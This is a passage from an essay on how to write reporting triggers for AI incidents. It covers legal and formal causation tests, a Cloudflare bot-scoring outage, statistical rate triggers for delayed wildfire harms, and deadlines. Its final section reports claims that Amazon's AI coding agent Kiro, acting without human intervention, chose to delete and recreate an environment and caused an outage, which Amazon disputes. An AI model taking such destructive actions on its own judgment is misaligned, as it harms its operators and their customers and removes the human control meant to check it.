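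Wright concedes that nobody can expect jurors or judges to apply the test in all its technical detail, and an engineer with an hour to file a report is in a worse position. In Wright's simplified version, the court asks whether the condition was necessary, then whether it was enough without the competing cause, and finally whether it was part of the completed story of how the injury happened, "no matter how minimal". The last question is the easiest to answer, but it sets no lower limit, so a forecast that was one megawatt too low would count.

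### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Computer scientists have approached the same cases with equations. The best-known definition has several versions, which Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls "by far the most influential accounts of causation out there". Halpern and Pearl's version in *Causes and Explanations* starts from a model, meaning a list of variables and an equation for how each depends on the others. Here the variables could be the forecast error, the trip and the outage, and the equation would produce an outage whenever the error and the trip add up to more than 500 megawatts.

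Slightly simplified, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- There is some setting of the other variables, real or imagined, under which the outcome depends on the event. Moving the other variables to that setting must not prevent the outcome while the event is in place.
- The event includes nothing superfluous. Lighting a match can be a cause of a fire, but lighting a match and sneezing cannot.

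The second condition separates this definition from a but-for test. For version C, the investigator imagines that the generator kept running. The outage then occurs with the 600-megawatt error but not without it, so the error is an actual cause. Halpern and Pearl similarly find that when two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, each match is an actual cause, whether either one alone would have burned the forest down or the fire needed both.

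For version B, whether the forecast error is an actual cause depends on which generator trips the investigator treats as possible, even though the events of the day are the same. If the generator can only lose 600 megawatts or nothing, the error is not an actual cause, because the trip leads to an outage whatever the forecast, and without the trip there is no outage. If the model also allows a trip of 400 megawatts, the error becomes an actual cause, because the outcome at that setting depends on the forecast.

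Halpern and Pearl consider it an advantage that causal judgements depend on the chosen model, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that this dependence makes judgements of actual causation partly subjective. That is tolerable in a long investigation, where other experts can challenge the model. In a reporting trigger, it would let the company decide whether to report by choosing the model.

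### Degrees and shares of responsibility

These definitions treat every cause alike. A reporting trigger could add a measure of how much each cause contributed and require a report only when the AI system's share was large enough. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines one such measure. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, changing any winning vote changes the result, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

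The forecast error has a degree of 1 in version A and 1/2 in version C, where the investigator has to remove the trip before the error makes a difference. In version B it is either 0 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows a smaller trip. A trigger set at any degree above 1/2 would require a report on the 300-megawatt error in version A but not on the 600-megawatt error in version C, because something else had also failed badly in version C.

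People seem to apply a similar discount without any formula. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual model or one based on how far off each player's count was. If engineers filling in a form judge the same way, they will play down an AI error whenever other things also went wrong, which is usually the case in a large outage.

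The degree of responsibility is more useful for design. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 for a good outcome has no backup. A grid operator could use it before any accident to find days when avoiding a blackout depended entirely on one forecast.

They also define a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. Each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10, though one is fully responsible for the death and the other nine are not responsible at all. An average like this would be a poor measure for an incident report, because a figure of 1/2 could mean that the forecast was certainly one of two sufficient causes, or that there was an even chance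 it had nothing to do with the outage. A regulator would follow up on those cases differently, so the form should record the size of the contribution separately from the reporter's confidence in it.

These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the harm. In version A, the error and the trip each have a degree of 1, which adds up to 2. To divide the unserved megawatts between the causes, an analyst can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The analyst introduces the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much harm each one adds.

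| Order in version B | Added by the forecast error | Added by the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error first | 0 MW | 400 MW |
| Trip first | 300 MW | 100 MW |
| Average | 150 MW | 250 MW |

The forecast's share is 150 of the 400 megawatts, or 37.5%. Because the shares always add up to the total, an analyst could sum each cause's shares over a year of outages and compare the results for forecasts, storms, worn equipment and staff mistakes. That would help a regulator decide where to spend money.

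The shares make a poor trigger because they depend on how finely the analyst divides the causes. Suppose the generator trip required both a faulty valve and an inspector's failure to notice the fault. The analyst now has three causes and six possible orders. The forecast error adds 300 megawatts in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the other four, so its share falls to 100 megawatts, or 25%. If the law required a report when AI accounted for at least 30% of the harm, the operator could avoid reporting by describing the generator's failure in more detail.

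The next table gives the results for the forecast error in all three versions.

| Measure of the forecast error | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause of an outage occurring | Yes | No | No |
| NESS test | Contributed | Contributed, if part of the trip can be counted | Contributed |
| Halpern and Pearl's definition | Cause | Cause only if the model allows a smaller trip | Cause |
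| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 0 or 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley share | 100 of 200 MW | 150 of 400 MW | 350 of 700 MW |
| Extra unserved demand because of the error | 200 MW | 300 MW | 600 MW |

### Asking how much worse the AI system made the harm

The bottom row is the best basis for a reporting rule. It requires only the actual outage and an estimate of the outage with an accurate forecast, so nobody has to list the causes or choose which other trips were possible. It also gives a clear answer in version B, where the definitions have the most trouble. That trouble came from treating the harm as something that either occurred or did not. When the harm is measured by its size, the forecast error is an ordinary but-for cause of 300 megawatts of it. The European Commission's phrase about harm "in its concrete form" has much the same effect.

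The size of the AI system's effect can also determine whether an event meets the severity threshold. In version B, the forecast error increased the outage from 100 to 400 megawatts, which made it reportable under the US electricity form's 300-megawatt threshold if it lasted long enough. But a rule should not require the AI system to have pushed the event over the threshold. If the threshold were 50 megawatts, the outage would have been reportable even without the forecast error, so that requirement would exclude a case in which a bad forecast quadrupled the size of the outage.

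A drafter still has to say what "without the AI error" means. The operator could compare the AI forecast with an accurate one or with a forecast from the older method it replaced. If the older method's forecast would have been 200 megawatts too low that day, the outage would have been 300 megawatts, and switching to AI added only 100 megawatts. That comparison helps in judging whether the operator should have bought the AI system. For a trigger, the accurate forecast is the better baseline, because actual demand is on record by the end of the day, whereas the operator may not have run the older method for years.

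The rule also needs a minimum, such as 10% of the harm, which all three versions easily exceed. But a minimum would miss cases where many small errors combine, as the mill owners' sewage did. Suppose 52 electricity retailers each rely on a forecast that is 15 megawatts too low, for a total shortfall of 780 megawatts, and 280 megawatts of demand go unserved. Correcting any one forecast would restore only 15 of those 280 megawatts, or about 5%, so no retailer would report. Yet if all 52 had bought the same product, one flaw in it would have caused the entire outage. The rule should therefore add up the errors of all copies of a system before applying the minimum. No retailer can see the total, so the vendor or the grid operator would have to report it.

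Some harms, such as death, can't usefully be measured by degree. Suppose a driver-assistance system steers towards a barrier just as a tyre bursts and pulls the car the same way, and either alone would have caused the same fatal crash. The system did not make the death any worse. For such cases, the rule can include the second question from Wright's simplified test and also cover an AI failure that would have been enough to cause the harm without the competing cause.

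Companies will often reply that the harm would have happened anyway, which may be a good argument about compensation. Wright (2022), in *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, describes a limit on damages for losses that would have occurred even if nobody had done anything wrong, and complains that people very often confuse it with the but-for test. In version B, if the trip was nobody's fault, this limit might spare the vendor from paying for the first 100 megawatts, but it has no bearing on whether the regulator should learn about the forecast.

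### Missed warnings

An AI system can contribute to harm by failing to act. Wright explains that an omission usually contributes by causing the failure of a process that would have prevented the harm. In the ignition case, the model ranks the tree, then a crew visits and trims it. A higher rank would have sent the crew earlier, so the low rank is a missed warning even though the model produced an output.

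Without a limit on which missed warnings count as causes, far too many events would be attributed to AI systems. The trimming crew's navigation app may have passed the tree a dozen times with the phone's camera facing it. If the app had detected the danger and raised an alarm, the fire would not have happened, so its failure to warn is a but-for cause. But the app was not meant to check trees. Negligence law has a comparable limit. It generally covers a driver who fails to brake, but Wright notes that American courts recognise only limited duties to protect people from dangers someone else created.

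A reporting rule can limit the missed warnings it counts to those the system was meant to give. The vendor's documentation is good evidence of what the system was meant to do, but it should not be the only evidence. If a pipeline's control room relied on a system to warn of leaks, and the vendor knew or should have known this, then the system was meant to warn of leaks.

A missed warning may also coincide with another failure further along. Suppose a leak detector stays silent and the valve that staff would have closed turns out to have seized. Neither a warning nor a working valve would have changed anything on its own, so neither failure is a but-for cause. Wright would focus on the point at which the preventive process irretrievably failed. If the valve had seized a week earlier, this approach points to the valve. It is a reasonable way to explain the accident, but finding out when a valve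 seized may take weeks. The operator should report the missed warning anyway, because the same detector may be protecting other pipelines whose valves work.

### Advice that a person accepted

The scheduler at the grid operator might sincerely say that experience alone would have led to the same plan. The forecast would then not count as a cause under a but-for test. Hart and Honoré did not apply their version of the NESS test to people's reasons for acting. Wright removed that restriction, so under his version advice can contribute to a decision even if the person had other sufficient reasons for it.

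For reporting, it is enough that the person received the output and acted in line with it. If the forecast was 600 megawatts too low and the scheduler added 100 as a precaution, the scheduler still accepted most of the error, and the remaining 500 megawatts should count. If the scheduler rejected the forecast and used another, the AI advice did not contribute, although a log of rejected forecasts would be a good record of near misses. The operator can check this against the schedule without asking anyone to reconstruct their thoughts.

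This rule will include some decisions that the AI system did not influence. A scheduler who never opened the forecast may have arrived at the same number. Acceptance is therefore only a reason to report, and an investigator determines whether the system influenced the decision. The alternative is to trust people's accounts of their own reasoning after an accident, when they may have much to lose by admitting that they followed or ignored the system.

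### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

An outage at Cloudflare tests where these rules put the boundary of an AI system. Cloudflare's network delivers web pages for other companies and protects their sites from attack. On November 18, 2025, much of its traffic stopped for about three hours, in what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019. The account it published that day is detailed enough to trace the chain of causes.

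One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine-learning model to score every request to a website so that customers can block bots. The model relies on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it considers. Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes because bots change their tactics. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file did not filter by database name, so after the change it returned duplicate rows, and the file more than doubled in size. The software that loaded the file had a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so normally in use. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed.

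The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's traffic software, or proxy, a customer used. Visitors to sites on the newer proxy got error pages. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people, while those who did not use the scores in their rules noticed nothing.

The wrong scores on the older proxy make that part of the outage an AI incident under the rules above. The system was meant to score requests, its scores were wrong, and customers had set up their sites to act on them. Customers on the same proxy who did not use the scores were unaffected, which is evidence that the scores caused the disruption. The classification holds even though the fault began in a database and the model itself may have been sound, because the system still produced wrong scores.

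Whether to attribute the error pages to AI is harder to decide. The newer proxy crashed before the model could produce any output. Cloudflare's account describes several conditions that were necessary for the crash, including the permissions change, the unfiltered query, the size limit and code that could not handle a file above that limit. Each is a but-for cause, as in version A, and none is an output of the model. A Shapley calculation would assign each of those four a quarter of the harm. Adding a fifth condition, such as the model's need for constant updates, would reduce each share to a fifth. AI's share would therefore depend entirely on whether someone had thought to add that condition.

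One argument for counting the crash is that the file existed only to feed a machine-learning model. Models that need fresh data every few minutes depend on many supporting systems, and a regulator studying AI in infrastructure should want to know how those systems fail. The OECD's broad definition could easily include the crash. The argument against counting it is that any large configuration file could have crashed the same software. Cloudflare's planned repairs included checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users and adding more switches to turn features off quickly. Both are sensible precautions for any software, and neither would change the model.

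For learning about AI, the error pages look more like a software incident in which the module that failed happened to be an AI product. A drafter who wants to include such cases can define the AI system to cover the software that loads its data. Either way, the form should record whether the fault was in the model, its data or the surrounding software, so that an analyst can separate a crash like this from a bad forecast.

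The timing also affects what a first report can contain. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Engineers suspected an attack because the bad file came and went at first, as only part of the database had the new permissions, and because Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, went down by coincidence. Cloudflare's timeline first records confidence that the feature file was the trigger at 13:37. Under a two-hour deadline like the FCC's, counted from the first detection, the report would have been due at 13:31, six minutes earlier, and might well have attributed the problem to an attack.

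## Handling effects that appear months later

In the ignition case, a tree that the AI model ranked low touches the power line and starts a fire many months after the crew postponed trimming it. A rule that looks back only a few weeks will miss the fire, while one that looks back years will include many fires unrelated to the ranking. An authority can avoid part of this problem by counting fires across many spans (stretches of line between two poles) instead of tracing each fire to its cause. All figures for the ignition case below are illustrative.

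### How far back to look

Suppose the delays between postponed trimming and the resulting fires follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 months, so that short delays are the most common and a few are very long. A look-back window of W months before the fire would include the postponed trimming for a share 1 − e^(−W/12) of those fires, which is 39% for a 6-month window and 86% for a 24-month window.

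Longer windows also cover more fires that would have happened anyway. Suppose the utility postpones trimming on 4,000 spans at once, which eventually causes 16 extra fires. Those spans would have had 20 fires a year even if the crew had trimmed them on time.

| Window | Extra fires covered | Ordinary fires covered | Ordinary fires added for each extra fire added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 10 | 1.6 |
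| 12 months | 10 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 24 months | 14 | 40 | 5.4 |
| 36 months | 15 | 60 | 14.6 |

Extending the period from one year to two seems worthwhile if reports are quick to read. A third year adds one or two more relevant reports, along with 20 irrelevant ones.

The utility must also keep its rankings for the whole window. If it ranks a million trees every month and each ranking takes up a kilobyte, two years of rankings fit on a memory stick. Keeping a five-megabyte aerial photograph with each ranking would take 120 terabytes for a 24-month window and 30 terabytes for a 6-month one.

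The exponential distribution is convenient but probably wrong for trees, which need time to grow into a line. If very short delays are rare and the mean is still 12 months, a 6-month window covers even fewer of the fires. Under a gamma distribution with shape 2, for example, it covers only 26% of them, while a 24-month window covers 91%.

A regulator can't correct a short window by studying the reports it receives, because nobody has to report fires that start after the window closes. With exponential delays and a 6-month window, the average delay among reported fires would be less than three months, so the regulator might conclude that six months was plenty. Vaccine researchers avoid this by setting a window for each outcome in advance. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) based theirs on the definitions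 of two US monitoring programmes and the advice of clinicians. For trees, a regulator could begin by using old trimming records to measure how long after a missed visit fires tended to start.

The rule also has to specify which ranking starts the window. If the model ranks every tree each month, even a 30-day window would include every vegetation fire, because there is always a recent ranking. It makes more sense to start the window on the date the crew would otherwise have trimmed the tree.

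### Why a rule about single fires can miss all of them

In the first year, the 4,000 spans have 30 fires, 20 ordinary and 10 extra. An investigator can't tell them apart because all 30 started when a branch touched a line.

The relative risk is the number of fires divided by the number expected without the postponement, or 30/20 = 1.5. The excess fraction is the share of the fires above the expected number:

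excess fraction = (observed − expected) / observed = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk = 1/3

If the utility reads this as a one-in-three chance that the postponement caused any given fire, it would report none of the 30 fires under a rule that requires a report when causation is more probable than not, even though the postponement added ten. It would still report none with 39 fires, but with 41 the excess fraction would pass one half and it would have to report all of them, including the 20 ordinary ones.

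American courts have often used this cut-off in lawsuits over medical products. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists several such decisions. In one of them, *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), a federal court in New York noted that epidemiological evidence is sufficient only if it shows a relative risk above two.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, explain why the excess fraction is not the probability that an exposure caused a particular case. The excess fraction counts only cases that would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure. It leaves out cases that the exposure contributed to only by making them occur earlier. In one of their examples, 24 veterans of a nuclear weapons test develop leukaemia within 20 years, but 18 would have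 done so without the radiation, so the excess fraction is 25%. The radiation may have contributed to only the six additional cases, or to all 24 if it made every case occur five years early. The counts are the same either way, so knowledge of the biology is needed to tell which happened.

Late trimming may also bring fires forward. A branch that would have reached the line in a wet January might reach it in a dry August, which could make the fire much worse. The postponement could therefore have contributed to anywhere from 10 to all 30 of the fires, assuming it prevented none and the expected number is right. The average probability that it contributed to a fire is then at least one third, but the probability for a particular fire could be far above or below that. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, similarly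 concludes that a relative risk below two can't settle on its own whether causation is more likely than not.

The gap between excess cases and all the cases an exposure contributed to can widen as the study gets longer. Greenland and Robins give the extreme example of people born in 1860 who caught rabies. Rabies killed all of them, but they would all have been dead 120 years after infection anyway, so the excess fraction at that point is zero. Similarly, a utility that compared total fires over a long enough period could miss the harm a postponement caused.

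Höfler (2005) notes in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that researchers usually have no objective criteria for telling from a single observation what caused an outcome, so they can only estimate average effects over many. This is a good reason to make the group of fires the reportable event.

### Counting the fires as a group

A rate trigger requires a report when the number of events in a group rises above what was expected, even if no single event has been traced to the AI system. If fires start independently of each other and 20 is the right expected number, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 30 or more is about 2%. A rule that required a report whenever this chance fell below 5% would cover the postponed spans. The utility would file one report for the whole group, without having to say what caused any particular fire. The report would give the number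 of fires, the spans, the model's version and the method used to calculate the expected number.

The 2% is the chance of seeing 30 or more fires if the postponement had no effect, not the chance that it had no effect, which also depends on how plausible an effect was beforehand. The 2% is too low if fires cluster, since one windstorm can start several in an afternoon. If clustering doubled the variance of the count, the chance of seeing 30 or more would be about 8%.

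The trigger works poorly for small groups. If the true relative risk is 1.5, a single test at the 5% level detects the effect only 22% of the time when five fires are expected, about 60% of the time when 20 are expected, and 99% of the time when 80 are expected. A small utility could use a harmful model for years without its own count looking unusual. The vendor or the regulator would have to add up the fires at all the utilities that use the model.

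Large utilities already have much of what they need to run a rate trigger. Under PG&E's *Fire Incident Enhanced Ignition Analysis Procedure*, staff add new ignitions to a tracker, do a preliminary check of whether each is reportable and send a daily update. In August 2024, PG&E (2024) announced a task force on ignitions after finding that the number of ignitions in the highest-risk periods was above its targets. The task force was an internal response to a rate, and a regulator could require a report at the same point.

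### Checking the count every month

A utility that counts its fires only at the end of the year would learn about a bad model late, but checking every month gives it twelve chances of a false alarm. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Monthly checks of a running total reuse data from earlier months, so the real figure is lower but still well above 5%.

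Drug and vaccine researchers handle this with sequential tests, which set a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated checks. The classical version, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares no increase with one particular increase that the analyst chooses beforehand, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains. The maximised version, MaxSPRT, uses whichever increase fits the data best. For counts like these, it works as follows:

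1. At each check, the analyst compares the total so far, O, with the expected total, E. If O is larger, the test statistic is O × ln(O/E) − (O − E). Otherwise it is zero.
2. Before monitoring starts, the analyst simulates many histories in which there is no real effect and records the highest value that the statistic reaches in each.
3. The threshold is the value that only 5% of those histories ever exceed.
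4. The first time the real statistic exceeds the threshold, the analyst declares a signal.

For 30 fires against 20 expected, the statistic is 2.16. With twelve monthly checks, the threshold corresponds to a false-alarm chance of roughly 1% at each check, so 30 fires by the end of the year would not be enough to raise the alarm, but about 32 would. Monthly checks require this higher count, but they make it possible to raise the alarm in March if the fires come early.

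In the Korean study, Jeong and colleagues retrospectively applied monthly tests to the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. The tests found signals for myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), and would have flagged both before the regulator acted on them. There was no signal for heart attacks, which later studies have not clearly linked to the vaccines, or for an unrelated bowel condition included as a check. However, the researchers knew how the vaccines had turned out and chose these outcomes partly because the answers were known, an advantage a regulator watching a new AI model would not have.

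Counts also change after the analyst has used them. Some fires enter the records late, which makes the latest total too low. Jeong and colleagues corrected for this by reducing the expected number to match the share of cases that had normally arrived by then. Other fires are later removed from the count, perhaps because an investigator finds that a faulty insulator started them. If that happened to three of the 30 fires, the chance of a count at least as high would rise from 2% to 8%. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, propose that analysts decide in advance what share of events might later drop out, such as up to 10%, and set the threshold high enough to allow for it. That would suit a rate trigger built on provisional reports.

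### Where the expected number comes from

So far we have assumed that 20 is the right expected number, but someone has to estimate it from a comparison group, and chance affects that group too. If the 20 came from an equally large set of spans that had 20 fires in the same year, the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 20 would be about 10%, not 2%. A comparison group five times as large would lower that to about 4%.

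A larger comparison group does not help if its spans differ from the postponed ones. The model postpones trimming for trees it rates as low-risk, so if it works at all, the postponed spans should have had fewer fires than the rest even with trimming on time. They can instead have a higher underlying risk if the utility also puts off spans that are hard to reach, where old trees hang over steep ground. Such differences between the groups distort the apparent effect of the postponement, a problem called confounding.

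| Fires per 1,000 postponed spans if trimmed on time | Expected fires | Relative risk | Excess fraction | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (safer than average) | 12 | 2.5 | 60% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 (average) | 20 | 1.5 | 33% | 2% |
| 7 (riskier than average) | 28 | 1.07 | 7% | 38% |

The same 30 fires could therefore be overwhelming evidence of a problem or no evidence at all. The case of safer spans is more worrying for a regulator, because comparison with the average makes the postponement look less harmful than it was.

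Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) measured how much such bias matters in vaccine monitoring in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. Using records of H1N1 flu vaccinations from 2009 and 2010, they tested for 93 outcomes that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe. Any signal for one of these "negative controls" was a false alarm. They checked the data monthly for nine months, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

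| Correction | False alarms, compared with the previous year's rates | False alarms, compared with the same people at other times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| For repeated checks only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| For bias only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| For both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

When Schuemie and colleagues used the previous year's rates, correcting for bias reduced false alarms more than correcting for repeated checks did. Comparing people with themselves produced few false alarms even without a correction. Schuemie and colleagues also note that researchers tend to badly underestimate bias, particularly in studies they designed themselves. A utility estimating its own expected number of fires would also have a financial reason to be optimistic.

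Comparing against past rates is risky partly because record-keeping changes. When researchers at the US Vaccine Safety Datalink tested weekly monitoring, an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed less likely to cause seizures than its replacement, contradicting earlier studies. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recorded seizure rates had changed over time, probably because data collection had improved. California's fire records could mislead an analyst in the same way because they have a gap and a new definition.

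Comparing each span with itself works less well for trees than for people, because an untrimmed tree grows closer to the line every month. It would be better to compare trees the model ranked just low enough to postpone with trees it ranked just too high. Better still, the utility could pick some postponed spans at random and trim them on the old schedule. It could also use negative controls, such as fires that start when a car hits a pole. If those fires were also 50% above expectation on the postponed spans, something other than trimming would probably explain the increase. Schuemie and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 negative controls, but a utility is unlikely to find even ten, so this would be a rough check and not a full correction.

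### When the authority has only reports

An authority may know which incidents people reported but not how many happened. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows what the authority can still infer if it knows each group's share of the population. Suppose one version of a driver-assistance system is in 20% of the cars on the road but 35% of the crash reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. If its crashes are at most 1.25 times as likely to be reported as the average crash, its true crash risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

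This would help with the injury case, because the authority could find a pattern of late warnings without deciding whether one driver was watching the road. Dai and colleagues tested the method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions. Using only a fraction of the data, it found groups that earlier research had identified as facing more harm. The method's weak point is that the authority can't derive the figure of 1.25 from reports alone. Manufacturers with good telemetry learn of far more of their crashes than others do, so the figure could be much higher for comparisons between companies. Comparing versions from the same manufacturer is safer.

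### Grouping incidents with a shared cause

The EU already groups small incidents in finance under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), its law on how financial firms manage technology failures. A firm must report an incident if it is "major". Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), several lesser incidents count together as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

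- they happened at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident

Suppose a bank's payment service, with two million customers, fails for 75 minutes in March and again in May, affecting 60,000 different customers each time. Neither failure alone exceeds the limits of 100,000 customers or two hours of downtime for a critical service, but together they exceed both, which is enough to make them a major incident. All but the smallest firms must check for such patterns every month. According to the European Commission, recurring incidents can indicate significant weaknesses in a firm's risk management. The EU's reporting template lets a firm report them together.

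The word "apparent" is useful for AI because the firm does not have to prove a common cause, though it still has to suspect one. A utility that records "vegetation contact" for all 30 fires has an apparent shared cause, but that cause is so broad that it covers every tree on the network. A drafter could instead group fires by the version of the model that ranked the trees, which the utility can look up without judging what caused each fire.

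DORA's six-month window would also be too short for rare events with long delays. A small utility that had one fire from a bad ranking this spring and another next spring would not group them. Each firm also checks only its own incidents, so the vendor or the regulator would have to look across firms, as with a rate trigger. Grouping needs no expected number of incidents, unlike a rate trigger, and can work with two, but it can't show that two is more than usual.

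### Tolerances for continuing harms

Some harms have no separate incidents to group. Gomez and colleagues found this gap when they stress-tested escalation criteria, and they call such harms standing conditions. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If any harm of this kind triggers a report, the trigger is always on and an authority learns nothing new from it, but if these harms never trigger a report, the authority never hears about them.

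Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which a company tracks the rate of a harm and reports when it moves outside an agreed range. Banks do this with fraud. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed a set level. For AI, companies would first agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, and only then set tolerances. Agreeing on categories comes first because two companies that define "risk factors" differently can't share a baseline. Gomez and colleagues accept that there are too few recorded AI incidents to set reliable baselines yet.

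A tolerance needs a fixed starting point. If a company compares each month only with the one before, a harm that grows by 3% a month never looks alarming but doubles in two years. A baseline can also make an existing harm seem acceptable. If the tree-ranking model was already in use when the utility first counted its fires, the expected number would be 30 and those fires would not trigger a report. The regulator should add an absolute limit, or base the expected number on a period or place without the model.

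*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that a rising count of AI incidents may reflect more harmful systems, wider use or more media interest. If complaints to a chatbot company double after a television documentary, its product has not necessarily become worse. The company's first report could give the number of users and any obvious reason for the change, and leave a full explanation for later.

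### When the deadline should start

When an effect is delayed, the due date can change by months depending on when the reporting period starts. Suppose the reporter has 15 days and the fire starts on August 10, 2026. On November 2, an engineer looks up the tree and finds its low ranking. On May 10, 2027, an investigation concludes that an earlier visit would have prevented the fire.

| Deadline starts at | Report due | What the utility knows by then |
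|---|---|---|
| The harm | August 25, 2026 | A branch touched the line |
| Suspicion of an AI link | November 17, 2026 | The model had ranked the tree low |
| Confirmation | May 25, 2027 | An earlier visit would have prevented the fire |

Starting the reporting clock at the harm gives a date that nobody can dispute, which works for reporting the fire itself. It doesn't work for reporting on the AI system, because the utility would miss the deadline before it had any reason to examine the ranking. Starting the clock when the cause is confirmed is circular, like any rule that waits for an established cause, and the utility could delay the report indefinitely by never finishing its investigation. Meanwhile, the model's ranking might postpone trimming on thousands more spans.

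Suspicion of a link is the best starting point for the AI part of the report, but it gives a company a reason not to look for one. A drafter can reduce this incentive by requiring a simple check, such as looking up the tree's ranking within 30 days of any reportable fire. The deadline would run from the first suspicion or the check's due date, whichever comes first. In the example, the check would be due on September 9 and the report on September 24, almost two months earlier than if the check depended on an engineer's curiosity. If the link were later confirmed, the utility would only have to update its report.

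The rule must also specify whose suspicion starts the deadline. The European Commission's text of Article 73 counts its maximum reporting periods from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The vendor's deadline could therefore start when only the utility knows about the fire. It would be fairer to give the utility its own deadline for telling the vendor and to start the vendor's deadline when it receives that message.

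A continuing harm may have no clear first day. Under DORA, a firm measures an incident's duration from when it occurred or, if the firm can't establish that, from when it detected the incident. If the firm learns that the incident began before detection, it counts from the first trace in its logs. An AI rule could date the harm the same way but keep the reporting deadline separate, so that discovering an earlier trace doesn't make the report late retroactively.

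With a rate trigger, the natural starting point for the deadline is the monthly check at which the count of fires crosses the threshold, since a statistical signal is a form of suspicion. No single fire can start the deadline. If the utility skips a check, the deadline should run from the day the check was due.

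## Deciding disputed cases and preserving the evidence

A rule that starts the deadline at the first suspicion of an AI link will lead to reports of events whose cause is still disputed. In the injury case, the driver blames a late warning and the manufacturer blames an inattentive driver. Suppose, for illustration, that the system sounded a warning and stopped steering four seconds before the impact, and that the cabin camera shows the driver looking down until two and a half seconds before it. Both accounts are then accurate but incomplete, because neither settles whether the system should have warned earlier. Only the manufacturer's logs can show when the system first lost track of the lane.

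| Party | What it knows | Effect of calling the crash user error |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | What the driver saw, heard and did, from memory | The driver may have to pay damages or face prosecution |
| Manufacturer | Vehicle logs, software version, design limits, similar complaints | It may avoid damages and a recall |
| Driver's insurer | The claim, the police report, other claims for the same model | It loses the chance to recover its payout from the manufacturer |
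| Regulator | The manufacturer's report and reports of other crashes | It can close the file sooner but may miss a defect |

The manufacturer has the best evidence and gains the most from the label. The insurer has the opposite interest but may not act on it, since hiring experts to examine the software could cost more than a modest claim is worth. The insurer's records are still useful to a regulator because they cover crashes the manufacturer never heard about.

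A drafter can remove much of the benefit of labeling an incident "user error" by requiring a report anyway, with the user error recorded on the form. NHTSA's 30-second rule already works this way, since the manufacturer has to report regardless of what the driver was doing.

### The Amazon Web Services dispute

Two accounts of an incident can agree on much of what happened but conflict over how to label it, as in the public dispute over a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had contributed to the outage. GeekWire, a technology news site, describes that report and Amazon's reply, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published an AWS spokesperson's comments to Reuters.

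| | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Someone had misconfigured a role, which controls access |
| Cause | An AI agent resolving an issue without human intervention | User error, "not AI" |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Effect | Interruption of a system that customers use | Loss of one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
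| Other incidents | A second disruption involving AI tools | None at AWS; a spokesperson placed the second event elsewhere in Amazon |

The newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Amazon has the logs, but it also sells AI agents to its cloud customers, so it was defending its product as well as its own operations.

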